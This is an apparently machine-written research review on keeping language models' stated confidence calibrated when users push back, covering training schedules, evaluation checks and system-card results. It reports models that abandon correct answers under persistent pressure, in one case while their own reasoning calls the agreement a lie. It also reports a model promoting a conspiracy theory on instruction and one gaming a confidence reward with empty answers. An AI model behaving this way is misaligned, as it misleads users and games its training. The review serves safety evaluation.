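Pressure can also help calibrate a model on neutral questions. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) found that models were less accurate on questions where misleading text easily changed their answers. Likewise, in the Pressure-Tune results, every model in the table gave up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones.

CaliDist uses this pattern to adjust confidence without retraining the model. It asks a classification question normally, then asks it again with distractors that point to the other labels, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is ...". It calculates two numbers from the replies. Instability $\mu$ is the fraction of replies that switch to another answer, with each switch weighted by the model's confidence in the new answer. The confidence shift $\delta$ is the difference between the original confidence and the average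 confidence under distraction. The reliability score is

$$\lambda=\frac{1-\mu}{\delta}.$$

(The formula also adds a tiny constant to $\delta$ so that it never divides by zero.)

Suppose a model chooses one of three labels with 90% confidence. After one distractor, it switches to another label with 80% confidence, and after the other, it keeps its original answer with 70% confidence. Then $\mu=0.8/2=0.4$, $\delta=|0.90-0.75|=0.15$ and $\lambda=0.6/0.15=4$. CaliDist rescales this score, converts it to a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the original confidence by that factor. It fits the conversion on a small labelled set by minimising the Brier score.

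Jawad and Caragea report that average ECE fell from 23 points to 7 across seven benchmarks and six models. But the factor is always below 1, so CaliDist can't correct underconfidence. The score can also be misleading when a model changes its answer but not its confidence. If the model in the example had reported 90% after both distractors, $\delta$ would be zero and $\lambda$ would be very large, even though one distractor had changed the model's answer.

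CaliDist improves the confidence attached to the original answer, but not the confidence the model would report to a user who was actually pressuring it.

### Which methods measured calibration

Each of the methods for language models worked on either the answers or the confidence, except for MTCal combined with ConfChat.

| Method | What the developer adjusts | Changes answers? | Changes confidence? | Calibration results |
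|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial hardening | Model weights | Yes | Unknown | None reported |
| Pressure-Tune | Model weights | Yes | Unknown | None reported |
| Consistency training | Model weights | Yes | Probably | None reported |
| MTCal | A separate estimator | No | Yes, as a separate score | ECE falls under persuasion |
| MTCal with ConfChat | The estimator and the choice of tokens | Yes | Yes, as a separate score | Reported for MTCal |
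| CaliDist | A correction fitted on labelled data | No | Yes, as a separate score | ECE falls on neutral questions |

Searches found no study that trains a language model's weights to withstand pressured questions and then reports its calibration, though one may exist. The methods that do have calibration results leave the weights unchanged. The closest study, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), measures ECE from the model's probabilities, but it studies fine-tuning that makes a model more sycophantic. Even if such training ruins calibration, training a model to resist pressure would not necessarily protect calibration, because a model can resist every objection and still be overconfident.

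It is therefore unknown whether late training on pressured questions keeps a language model calibrated. In a first experiment, researchers could take a model trained with RLCR, which rewards correct answers and penalizes the squared error of the stated confidence, and apply the same reward to the answer and percentage it gives after a user objects. They would need to choose at random which answers the user challenges and include real evidence in some of the challenges. Comparing this model with one given the same amount of extra RLCR training on neutral questions would show whether the pressured questions made the difference.

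### Mixing ordinary and adversarial questions

Such an experiment would also need ordinary questions in the training data. In *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, Li and Michael (2022) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found that training on adversarially collected examples made calibration worse, especially on ambiguous inputs, and that mixing in ordinary examples reduced the damage. The ordinary examples came from the standard datasets SNLI, MNLI and FEVER-NLI, according to their correction to the paper.

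The way people collect adversarial examples may be part of the cause. They look for inputs that a model gets wrong and often keep only those whose label other people agree on. The resulting data contain many hard examples with one clear answer and few ambiguous ones, so they give a model little practice at dividing its probability between labels.

With a different training target, purely adversarial data could cause underconfidence instead. Suppose a model gets 70% of ordinary questions and 30% of adversarial ones right, and can't tell the two kinds apart. If the reward depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy, the best constant report depends on the mix:

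| Share of adversarial questions in training | Confidence learned | Error on ordinary questions | Error on adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 40 points underconfident | None |
| 50% | 50% | 20 points underconfident | 20 points overconfident |
| 10% | 66% | 4 points underconfident | 36 points overconfident |

If the model could recognise adversarial questions, it could learn from either of the mixed sets to report 70% confidence on ordinary questions and 30% on adversarial ones. The mix matters less when a developer adds objections to a random sample of ordinary questions, because the confidence that is correct without an objection stays correct as long as the model keeps its answers.

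Freeman and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial examples needn't dominate the training data. They varied the share of prompts that argued for a wrong answer, with the rest arguing for the right one. Below a certain share, the model took much longer to learn to resist the false arguments, but above it, raising the share further made little difference. They measured only accuracy, however, so the best share for calibration could be different.

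## Placing the adversarial stage in the training order

A developer can mix pressured questions into an earlier stage of training or add them at the end, after the model has learned to answer questions and report calibrated confidence. There are good reasons to wait, but not all of them support a separate last phase with its own reward. Each experiment below tests part of this choice, but none compares early and late training on the same pressured questions.

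### Reasons to train late

Further training can damage calibration even while accuracy improves. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions and tracked the expected calibration error (ECE) of its answer probabilities. ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Standard fine-tuning ended with 81% accuracy and an ECE of 17 points. The cause is probably the training target, which puts 100% probability on the correct option for every question, so extra training keeps raising confidence, even on questions where the model should be unsure.

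Their remedy keeps a frozen copy of the model from the point where ECE was lowest, and penalises the model for moving away from it. If $p$ stands for the model's current probabilities and $p^{\text{early}}$ for the copy's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p\bigr)+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q\,\|\,p\bigr).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties. The probabilities $q$ come from the copy's internal activity and are highest for the option whose typical activity most resembles the activity on this question. With both penalties, the final ECE was 3.6 points and accuracy was still 81%. ECE was 9.7 points when the copy came from later in training.

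A developer could use the same kind of penalty in an adversarial stage, with the calibrated model as the frozen copy. The developer would have to give the copy the neutral version of each question, because otherwise the penalty would preserve the copy's reaction to pressure. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Later training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration can change sharply from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. But in *The Magic Correlations* (2026), the kinds of task on which a model's confidence tracked its accuracy stayed largely the same through supervised fine-tuning. A developer who trains on pressured questions early would have to check after every later stage whether the model was still calibrated on them.

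Another reason to wait is that models mostly learn to give in to pushback during post-training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the base model to the released one. After each right answer to a multiple-choice question, the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". They sorted the answers into five groups by how strongly the model preferred them to a wrong option.

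The three base models that could be tested in conversation mostly kept their answers after a bare objection, and almost never dropped those in the firmest group. The released models dropped more than half of the answers in their least firm group and between 6% and 52% in their firmest. Training a base model to resist bare objections would therefore correct little.

Later training stages affected models' tendency to give in to pressure in different ways. The Tülu 3 models gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced the tendency. In the OLMo 2 models, it grew at every stage. If a developer trained a model to resist pressure halfway through post-training, the next stage could strengthen or weaken that resistance.

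The case for delaying the adversarial stage is weaker when the question itself contains a hint. Yao and colleagues found that every base model already moved towards an answer suggested in the question, and gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger. An earlier stage would therefore have this behaviour to address.

### Aiming at the model that will be released

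Attacks collected early, like those of Freeman and colleagues, miss weaknesses that appear later in training. A developer who waits until the model is nearly finished can search for the kinds of pressure that affect that version.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes one way to do this for honesty. The developer samples the model's answers to each pressured prompt and favours prompts where the model contradicts its established belief. The developer then trains the model on its own honest answers, so that it learns to answer those prompts as it answers the plain request.

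This selection would cause a problem for calibration. Models tend to give up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so an objection in the selected examples would be a sign that the answer is wrong. The developer could instead look for messages and subjects that cause trouble, then challenge a random sample of answers within each subject.

The model also needs some calibration on neutral questions before the adversarial stage, because training it to keep its neutral confidence under pressure preserves any error in that confidence.

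### What could go wrong in a short last phase

A model might learn a surface habit, such as repeating its earlier percentage whenever a user writes "I am sure you are wrong", and still change its confidence when the objection is polite or in another language. Pressure-Tune transferred unevenly to beliefs stated in the original question, which suggests that this risk is real.

In *The Confidence Collision*, Phan (2026) proposes adding a separate training phase after alignment. Trainers would give the model misleading or conflicting sources and reward it for noticing the conflict and expressing suitable uncertainty. They would check a small, varying share of its responses against trusted references. The proposal is self-published and reports no experiments, and Phan warns that a model might learn to appear calibrated without being so.

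A last phase can also erase earlier skills, and there is no later stage to restore them. Freeman and colleagues' arithmetic training erased copying in this way. Mixing in ordinary questions may reduce this risk, but it doesn't help if the reward is higher for bad answers.

### Training confidence after correctness

In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when confidence training comes last and replaces correctness training. Their method, CoCA, has the model state its confidence before it answers. The model attempts each question several times, and its target confidence is the share of correct attempts.

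In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained for one epoch with only a correctness reward, then for another with only a confidence reward. During the second epoch, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. The model reported a confidence of 0.003 on a complete question about two parallel vectors, writing that it needed more context, and 0.005 on a trigonometry problem, writing that the instruction was unclear.

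These empty answers earn almost the full confidence reward. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, reports confidence $c$ and makes $G$ attempts, its average squared error is

$$(c-p)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{G}.$$

The last term comes from chance variation in the number of right answers. With eight attempts, a model that has a 50% chance of success and reports exactly 50% still loses about 0.03 on average, while a model that always fails and reports 0% loses nothing. Always failing also removes the need to judge how hard each question is, which is probably the larger advantage.

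CoCA avoids this by training correctness and confidence together and applying each reward only to its own tokens, as in DCPO. The table gives averages over four maths datasets and two factual ones.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Factual accuracy | Factual ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 44% | 52 points | 30% | 58 points |
| Correctness only | 52% | 46 points | 31% | 58 points |
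| Correctness and confidence together | 48% | 10 points | 29% | 26 points |

The jointly trained model was a few points less accurate on maths than the one trained only on correctness, but it was far better calibrated and still answered the questions.

This experiment is evidence against dropping the correctness reward, but it doesn't show that training late is harmful, because Li, Wu and colleagues didn't try a second epoch that kept both rewards. Their two-epoch run was also longer than the joint runs, and they show its failure with training curves and examples but don't report its final accuracy.

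The warning applies to pressured questions, because a model that refuses every question can also report 0% confidence both before and after an objection.

### Why CALIBER starts with confidence

Training confidence alone may be useful at first. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues start with a warm-up phase that rewards only a valid format and the confidence report the model makes before reasoning. They then add rewards for correctness and for the later confidence report. The warm-up takes 400 of the 500 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 500 for the 30-billion one.

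Without the warm-up, the early confidence reports collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. This happened because GRPO adds up all the rewards for an attempt before comparing the total with those of the other attempts in its group.

Suppose the model succeeds on half of its attempts. Early reports of 60% and 70% then earn 0.99 and 0.96. That difference is only 0.03, while a right answer earns a full point more than a wrong one, so the correctness reward far outweighs the reward for the early report. If every attempt reports 70%, the early reward is the same for all of them, and the model learns nothing from it.

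Finlay and colleagues chose the warm-up lengths by checking when the range of reports became consistently wide. They don't give calibration results for a model trained without the warm-up, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the same order, since RLCR worked better in most of their tests when it followed fine-tuning on a full range of confidence levels.

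The warm-up had no correctness reward either, yet the smaller CALIBER model finished with 78% accuracy on maths, compared with 79% after correctness-only training. The joint training that followed may have repaired any damage. It may also have helped that a response received no reward unless it contained an answer in the required format, which ruled out some kinds of refusal. Together with the CoCA result, this suggests that a developer can start by training confidence alone but shouldn't finish that way. Swapping the order of the phases within one set-up would test this properly.

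### How the last method changes confidence

The method used in the last stage also affects where a model's confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. One was trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions, and another by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

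They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured its top choice for the next token. They tested whether this score, taken before any reasoning, separated the problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't. For the score taken after reasoning, they compared a majority vote over many solutions with a vote among only the 10% with the highest scores.

| Training method | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, ordinary vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
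|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was misleading, because it tended to be higher on problems the model went on to fail. Its confidence in a completed solution was the most useful of all. After distillation, early confidence was informative, but late in the reasoning the model became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence was most useful during the reasoning, when it helped identify solutions worth abandoning.

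These results don't show which method should come last, because Li, Du and colleagues didn't apply the methods one after another. They also couldn't calculate ECE directly from the confidence score, which isn't a probability of being right, and two of their four test sets have only 30 problems each. But the differences are large enough that a developer shouldn't reuse a confidence threshold, or a separate confidence estimator, from before the adversarial stage.

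### Fine-tuning towards sycophancy

If late training easily ruins calibration, rewarding a model for agreeing with false claims should clearly damage it. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tests this with Qwen3-8B and 3,000 trivia questions. In each prompt, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user and earned 0.2 for doing neither. It could also earn up to 0.5 for using words such as "definitely" and "certainly".

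Calibration on 1,000 neutral exam questions didn't collapse, despite the paper's title. The ECE of the model's answer probabilities was 9.7 points before training and 10.3 after 750 steps, a difference that wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.38$). A control model that learned the correct trivia answers by supervised fine-tuning had an ECE of 9.9 points.

The paper then recalibrates each model by using 200 labelled questions to fit 20 numbers that adjust the model's probabilities for the four options. The table gives the results on the other 800 questions.

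| Model | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 points |
| Trained on correct answers | 3.7 points |
| Trained towards sycophancy | 4.2 points |

Recalibration removed about 60% of the sycophancy-trained model's ECE on these 800 questions, which had been 10.7 points. Chance is a simpler explanation for the remaining half-point gap from the control than lasting damage, which is the paper's interpretation, because the original model did worse than both after the same adjustment.

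This is weak evidence that calibration survives bad late training, because the training may hardly have changed the model. The model corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations beforehand, and the paper doesn't report how often it agreed with the user afterwards. The reward also depended on particular words, so a response could earn the full point by mentioning the user's wrong answer without using a word such as "wrong" or "actually", even if it then gave the right answer.

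The test also used only neutral questions, so it can't show whether sycophancy training causes collapse under pressure. The repair doesn't change the percentages that the model writes.

### A schedule

The evidence favours introducing pressured questions late in training, while continuing to train correctness and confidence jointly. Experiments on neutral questions support most of the steps, but steps 4 and 5, which make up the adversarial stage, are inferences.

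| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finish ordinary supervised fine-tuning and preference training. | Inferred | Models mostly learn to give way to bare objections in these stages. |
| 2. Teach the model to use a wide range of confidence levels. | Tested on neutral questions | Fine-tuning on balanced confidence levels improved most later results. |
| 3. Reward correctness and calibration together. | Tested on neutral questions | RLCR and CoCA reduced ECE and mostly kept accuracy. |
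| 4. Search for pressure that changes this model's answers or confidence, and search again as it changes. | Inferred for calibration | Older attacks can miss new weaknesses. |
| 5. Add pressured questions to the neutral ones and keep both rewards. | Inferred | Training on confidence alone after correctness led to empty answers. |
| 6. Choose when to stop by calibration as well as accuracy. | Tested on neutral questions, inferred under pressure | ECE can rise while accuracy is still improving. |
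| 7. Recalibrate the internal probabilities on new labelled questions. | Tested on neutral questions, inferred under pressure | About 200 questions removed much of the error in one model. |

A developer who trains the model again after step 7, for example to add a skill or change its style, should return to step 4, because the new training may have changed the model's calibration and its response to pressure.

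## Checking whether the training worked

After the adversarial stage, a developer needs to know whether the model's confidence stays calibrated under pressure in general or only against the messages used in training. The training could also have damaged calibration on neutral questions or made the model ignore evidence. Each possibility needs its own test, with questions the model didn't see in training.

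### Six checks

| Check | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|
| 1. Neutral questions | Training damaged ordinary calibration |
| 2. Pressured questions of the trained kind | Training failed at its main task |
| 3. Unseen kinds of pressure | The model learned to resist particular messages |
| 4. Hard neutral questions | Confidence doesn't fall enough when accuracy does |
| 5. Hard questions under pressure | The protection fails where the model is least reliable |
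| 6. Real evidence that should change the answer | The model has become stubborn |

The early checks help explain the later ones. If a model is badly calibrated on neutral questions, its errors in check 2 may have little to do with pressure. Check 5 is likewise hard to interpret without check 4, because the hard-easy effect makes many models overconfident on hard questions before anyone objects.

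The developer should run every check on the model before and after the adversarial stage, and report accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC each time. For the pressured checks, the paired test also shows which answers changed. For check 6, the most direct measure of stubbornness is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects. CoPE-Bench's format suits this check because some of its prompts contain both pressure and evidence.

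Check 3 should use pressure that differs from the training pressure in more than wording. If the training used bare objections, the check could use demands for certainty, emotional appeals or an objection in another language. The developer has to set these aside before training starts and can't use them to decide when to stop training. Otherwise, they will tend to pick the version of the model that happens to do well on them, and the results will look better than they would on new kinds of pressure.

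### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. The arrows show the change from before the adversarial stage to after it.

| Check | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% → 70% | 4 → 4 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Trained pressure | 60% → 68% | 20 → 9 | 0.26 → 0.20 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| Unseen pressure | 60% → 62% | 20 → 15 | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.66 → 0.66 |
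| Hard, neutral | 40% → 40% | 12 → 12 | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.66 → 0.66 |
| Hard, trained pressure | 30% → 36% | 30 → 22 | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.68 → 0.66 |
| Sound evidence | 80% → 74% | 4 → 8 | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.73 → 0.69 |

(In each check, the model reports two confidence levels, 30 points apart and equally common. Both are too high by the same amount.)

The training reduced ECE by 11 points under the kind of pressure it used, but by only 5 points under unseen pressure, so less than half of the improvement carried over. The developer could say that the model better resists the messages it was trained on, but not that it is calibrated under pressure in general.

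Most of the improvement in ECE under trained pressure came from more accurate answers. Accuracy rose by 8 points because the model abandoned fewer correct answers, while its average confidence fell by only 3 points, from 80% to 77%. A developer who saw only the ECE might think the model had become much better at judging its own answers.

The last row shows that the model benefited less from sound evidence after training. Before training, sound evidence raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, so if the model kept all its right answers, it corrected 10 of every 30 wrong ones. After training, it corrected only 4.

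These results don't show that the pressured questions caused the improvement. If a control model with the same amount of extra training on neutral questions also reached an ECE of 15 points under unseen pressure, the pressured questions added nothing there.

### How a loss of spread could fake the result

Suppose the trained model had instead learned to report 77% confidence for every answer, with the same accuracy as in the table. Its ECE would be 9 points under trained pressure, where it is right 68% of the time, and 15 points under unseen pressure, where it is right 62% of the time. Both figures match those of the actual trained model, whose confidence still varies.

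| Model, under trained pressure | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 points | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| After training, confidence still varies | 9 points | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| After training, always reports 77% | 9 points | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Even the Brier score improves for the model that always reports 77%, because the gain from lower overconfidence and higher accuracy is larger than the loss from no longer ranking its answers by confidence. AUROC and check 4 do reveal the problem. On hard neutral questions, this model would be overconfident by 37 points instead of 12.

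### How small samples distort ECE

ECE is usually too high when the sample is small. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel. In a bin of ten answers at 70% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model gets exactly seven right only 27% of the time, and any other number adds to its ECE.

For a bin of $n$ answers with true accuracy $p$, the average gap due to chance is roughly

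$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

The table gives the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model should expect if its accuracy is close to 70% in every bin.

| Number of questions | Answers spread evenly over ten bins | All answers in one bin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.4 points |

With 100 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model could therefore get the 9 points in the worked example. The table also shows that small samples favour a model that always states the same confidence. Its answers all fall into one bin, so its ECE can be 7 points lower than that of an equally well-calibrated model that uses the whole scale.

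Chance also affects the comparison between two runs. In the worked example, the change in ECE has a standard error of about 7 points with 100 questions and 2 points with 1,000, if the runs before and after training are independent. With 100 questions, the 5-point fall under unseen pressure could easily be due to chance.

A developer can estimate the distortion by simulation. The simulation randomly marks each answer right or wrong, with the probability of right equal to the model's reported confidence, and then calculates the ECE of the simulated results. The average ECE over many repetitions is what a perfectly calibrated model would get, on average, with the same confidences and number of questions.

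### The illusion of robustness

A model can also pass an attack test because the attack isn't working properly. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* with text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. Many automated attacks on classifiers try small changes to the text and keep those that lower the probability of the current label. If that probability appears to stay at 100% after every change, the attack has no basis for choosing which changes to keep.

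Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and the score of the one it prefers is higher by $g$. Its confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

If a change of wording reduces $g$ from 4 to 3, confidence at the normal temperature of 1 falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, and the attack can use that drop to detect progress. At a temperature of 0.1, confidence is 100% to ten decimal places both before and after the change, which hides the progress. A very high temperature also hides it, by keeping confidence close to 50%. But temperature doesn't affect how easy the classifier is to fool, because the label still changes when $g$ drops below zero.

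Raina and colleagues tested this on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives results for one attack that replaces words.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89% | 20% |
| Standard adversarial training | 88% | 27% |
| Standard training, temperature lowered afterwards | 89% | 59% |
| Adversarial training with normalised gradients | 89% | 64% |

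Lowering the temperature of an ordinary classifier tripled its accuracy under attack without changing any labels on the original reviews. Raising the temperature had a much smaller effect, with accuracy under attack reaching 25%.

The last row shows how this can happen by accident. Gradient normalisation, which rescales the updates during training, pushed average confidence above 99.9%. Researchers who saw only the attack results could have credited the adversarial training with a large gain. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when Raina and colleagues recalibrated the models. An attacker who can see the probabilities can also recalibrate them.

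These were small classifiers, and someone arguing with a chatbot doesn't need its token probabilities. But the problem does apply to automated searches for messages that change a language model's confidence. The search by Obadinma and Zhu kept rewordings that lowered the model's stated percentage. If a model always reported 95%, such a search would have no basis for choosing between rewordings, and its failure could be mistaken for robustness.

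### Why the attacks must be rerun

Let $\theta_1$ be the weights of the trained model, $S$ the set of permitted messages and $\ell$ the error that each message causes. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the worst message for the model before training, then

$$\ell(\theta_1;m_{\text{old}})\le\max_{m\in S}\ell(\theta_1;m).$$

Replaying old attacks therefore gives only a lower bound on the trained model's worst error. This bound may be far too low because training teaches the model to resist those same messages. A new search against the trained model can find remaining weaknesses, but it also gives only a lower bound because it may miss the worst message or get stuck, as happened with the overconfident classifiers.

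The developer should replay the old attacks, search for new ones against the trained model, and report the worst result from either. If the search relies on probabilities, the developer should also run it after recalibration. If the model always writes the same percentage, temperature scaling can't make it vary, but the search could follow the token probability of the answer instead, or try many messages without any feedback. Results for ordinary users should go in a separate column, because the worst message a search finds may be very unlike anything a user would write.

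### Pressure that lasts

A test of unseen pressure can also apply more of the same pressure than the model faced in training. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a mistaken user who never gives in. It reads each reply and writes a new one-sentence challenge, choosing from 24 tactics such as direct disagreement and emotional appeals. The conversation lasts up to 25 turns, including the opening question. After every turn, another model judges whether the tested model has asserted the user's false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

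Tang and colleagues used 100 questions that assume something false and 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype. For the false assumptions, the share of questions on which each model had given in was:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
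| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

(These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't state the correct position at the start.)

A five-turn test would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures. After five turns, the model had not given in on 75 questions, but by turn 25 it had given in on 40 of them. The models were more resistant on stereotypes, but GPT-5.6 Terra still gave in on 20% of those questions within 25 turns, always after the fifth.

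A person labelled 100 of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 88% of the labels matched. That is enough agreement to trust the large differences in the table, but not the small ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own figures are the least certain.

Scripts written in advance caused far fewer failures than a user who responded to the model. A developer who uses a fixed list of messages to test the model under unseen pressure may therefore underestimate how often it fails.

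Tang and colleagues measured whether models gave up a position, not how confident the models were. For models whose reasoning could be read, they analysed turns in which the model gave in, and found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of them. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the lights detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning, the model described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

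Tang and colleagues conclude that models choose to please the user. Reasoning text is imperfect evidence of what drives a reply, but if their conclusion is right, a high stated confidence in the user's claim would be insincere as well as miscalibrated. To check whether the model is insincere or only miscalibrated, a tester could also ask for its answer and confidence in a fresh conversation. SPINE ends each conversation when the model gives in, so the tester would also have to continue past that point.

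### Changes of wording

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three measures of how confidence responds to changes in language. Robustness is high if confidence stays the same when the prompt's wording changes but the answer's meaning does not. Stability is high if confidence stays the same across different wordings of one answer. Sensitivity is high if confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes.

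For robustness, they compare the confidences $c_i^{(m)}$ that question $i$ gets with different prompts $m$:

$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SD}_m\bigl(c_i^{(m)}\bigr).$$

SD is the standard deviation across only those prompts that lead to equivalent answers. A rewording that changes the answer doesn't count against robustness, so the developer has to report such changes separately.

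Researchers applied the measures to ten ways of estimating confidence, using 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. Most methods were robust and stable but had low sensitivity, meaning they gave similar confidence to answers with different meanings, even though usually at most one of those answers could be right.

The usual scores can miss this. Xia and colleagues simulated questions of varying difficulty, with several answers to each, and compared estimators that ignored the answer:

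| What the estimator reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average accuracy over all questions | 0 points | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The chance of success on this question | 1 point | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

AUROC reveals the flaw in the estimator in the top row, but the estimator in the bottom row does well on all three of the usual measures despite its flaw. The bottom estimator's confidence is useful for deciding which questions need checking, but it can't help a user choose between two answers to the same question.

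Suppose a model says with 70% confidence that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, then, after an objection, says 1867 with the same confidence. If it does this only occasionally, its AUROC over many questions could still look good. The developer should therefore list the cases where the answer changed and compare the model's confidence in the old and new answers with how often each was right.

Since Xia and colleagues varied wording without adding social pressure, a good result on their measures doesn't replace check 3.

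### What MASK measures

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. In recent cards, the closest thing to a test of confidence under pressure is MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own belief when a user or developer pushes it to.

A model can do well on MASK and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the Suez Canal opened in 1867, reports 99% confidence, and repeats both under pressure. It passes MASK because its statement matches its belief, but if it is often this confident in wrong answers, it is badly calibrated. Another model might report well-calibrated confidence to ordinary users but fail MASK because it writes a press statement that contradicts its beliefs when a developer tells it to.

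Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes two versions of one model with different safeguards. On the 904 public MASK prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview in April. It stayed consistent with its beliefs on about 85% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. With 904 prompts, chance is an unlikely explanation for a 6-point difference. (Mythos Preview had scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card.)

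Anthropic traced the drop to system prompts. When a system prompt told Mythos 5.1 to promote a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landing was faked, it was more willing to do so than earlier models. Its reasoning described the claim as false but the request as "low-harm". This is dishonest by MASK's definition, but it isn't evidence that the model's confidence collapses when a user objects. In a separate automated audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic towards users than previous models.

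### What else the system cards report

The same card reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that models answer without searching the web. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with nothing added or subtracted when the model declines to answer. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

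on average, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above 50%. The score therefore tests a model's judgement at a single threshold. It makes no difference whether the model is 55% or 99% confident in the answers it gives.

Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It declined about 2% of the questions, which implies that it got roughly 77% right and 21% wrong. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar pattern in the earlier Fable 5, which ranked first on the same benchmark for accuracy but 15th for declining questions it couldn't answer correctly.

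OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's September card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) covers attempts to bypass safeguards, unauthorised actions, and how easily OpenAI can monitor the model's reasoning. It doesn't mention calibration or honesty under pressure, but it is a short summary, so OpenAI may still have tested them. OpenAI cautions in a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Likewise, passing all six checks doesn't establish that a model will stay calibrated in other settings.

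| Measure | What it tests | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPINE | Whether the model asserts a false claim during a long argument | Its confidence, and whether it accepts good corrections |
| MASK | Whether the model contradicts its own belief when pushed | Whether the belief is right, and its confidence in it |
| AA-Omniscience net score | Whether right answers outnumber wrong ones | Its exact confidence, and its behaviour under pressure |
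| Anthropic's sycophancy score | Unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology | Whether its confidence matches its accuracy |

None of these measures gives an ECE or AUROC for a model under pressure.

### Models that recognise tests

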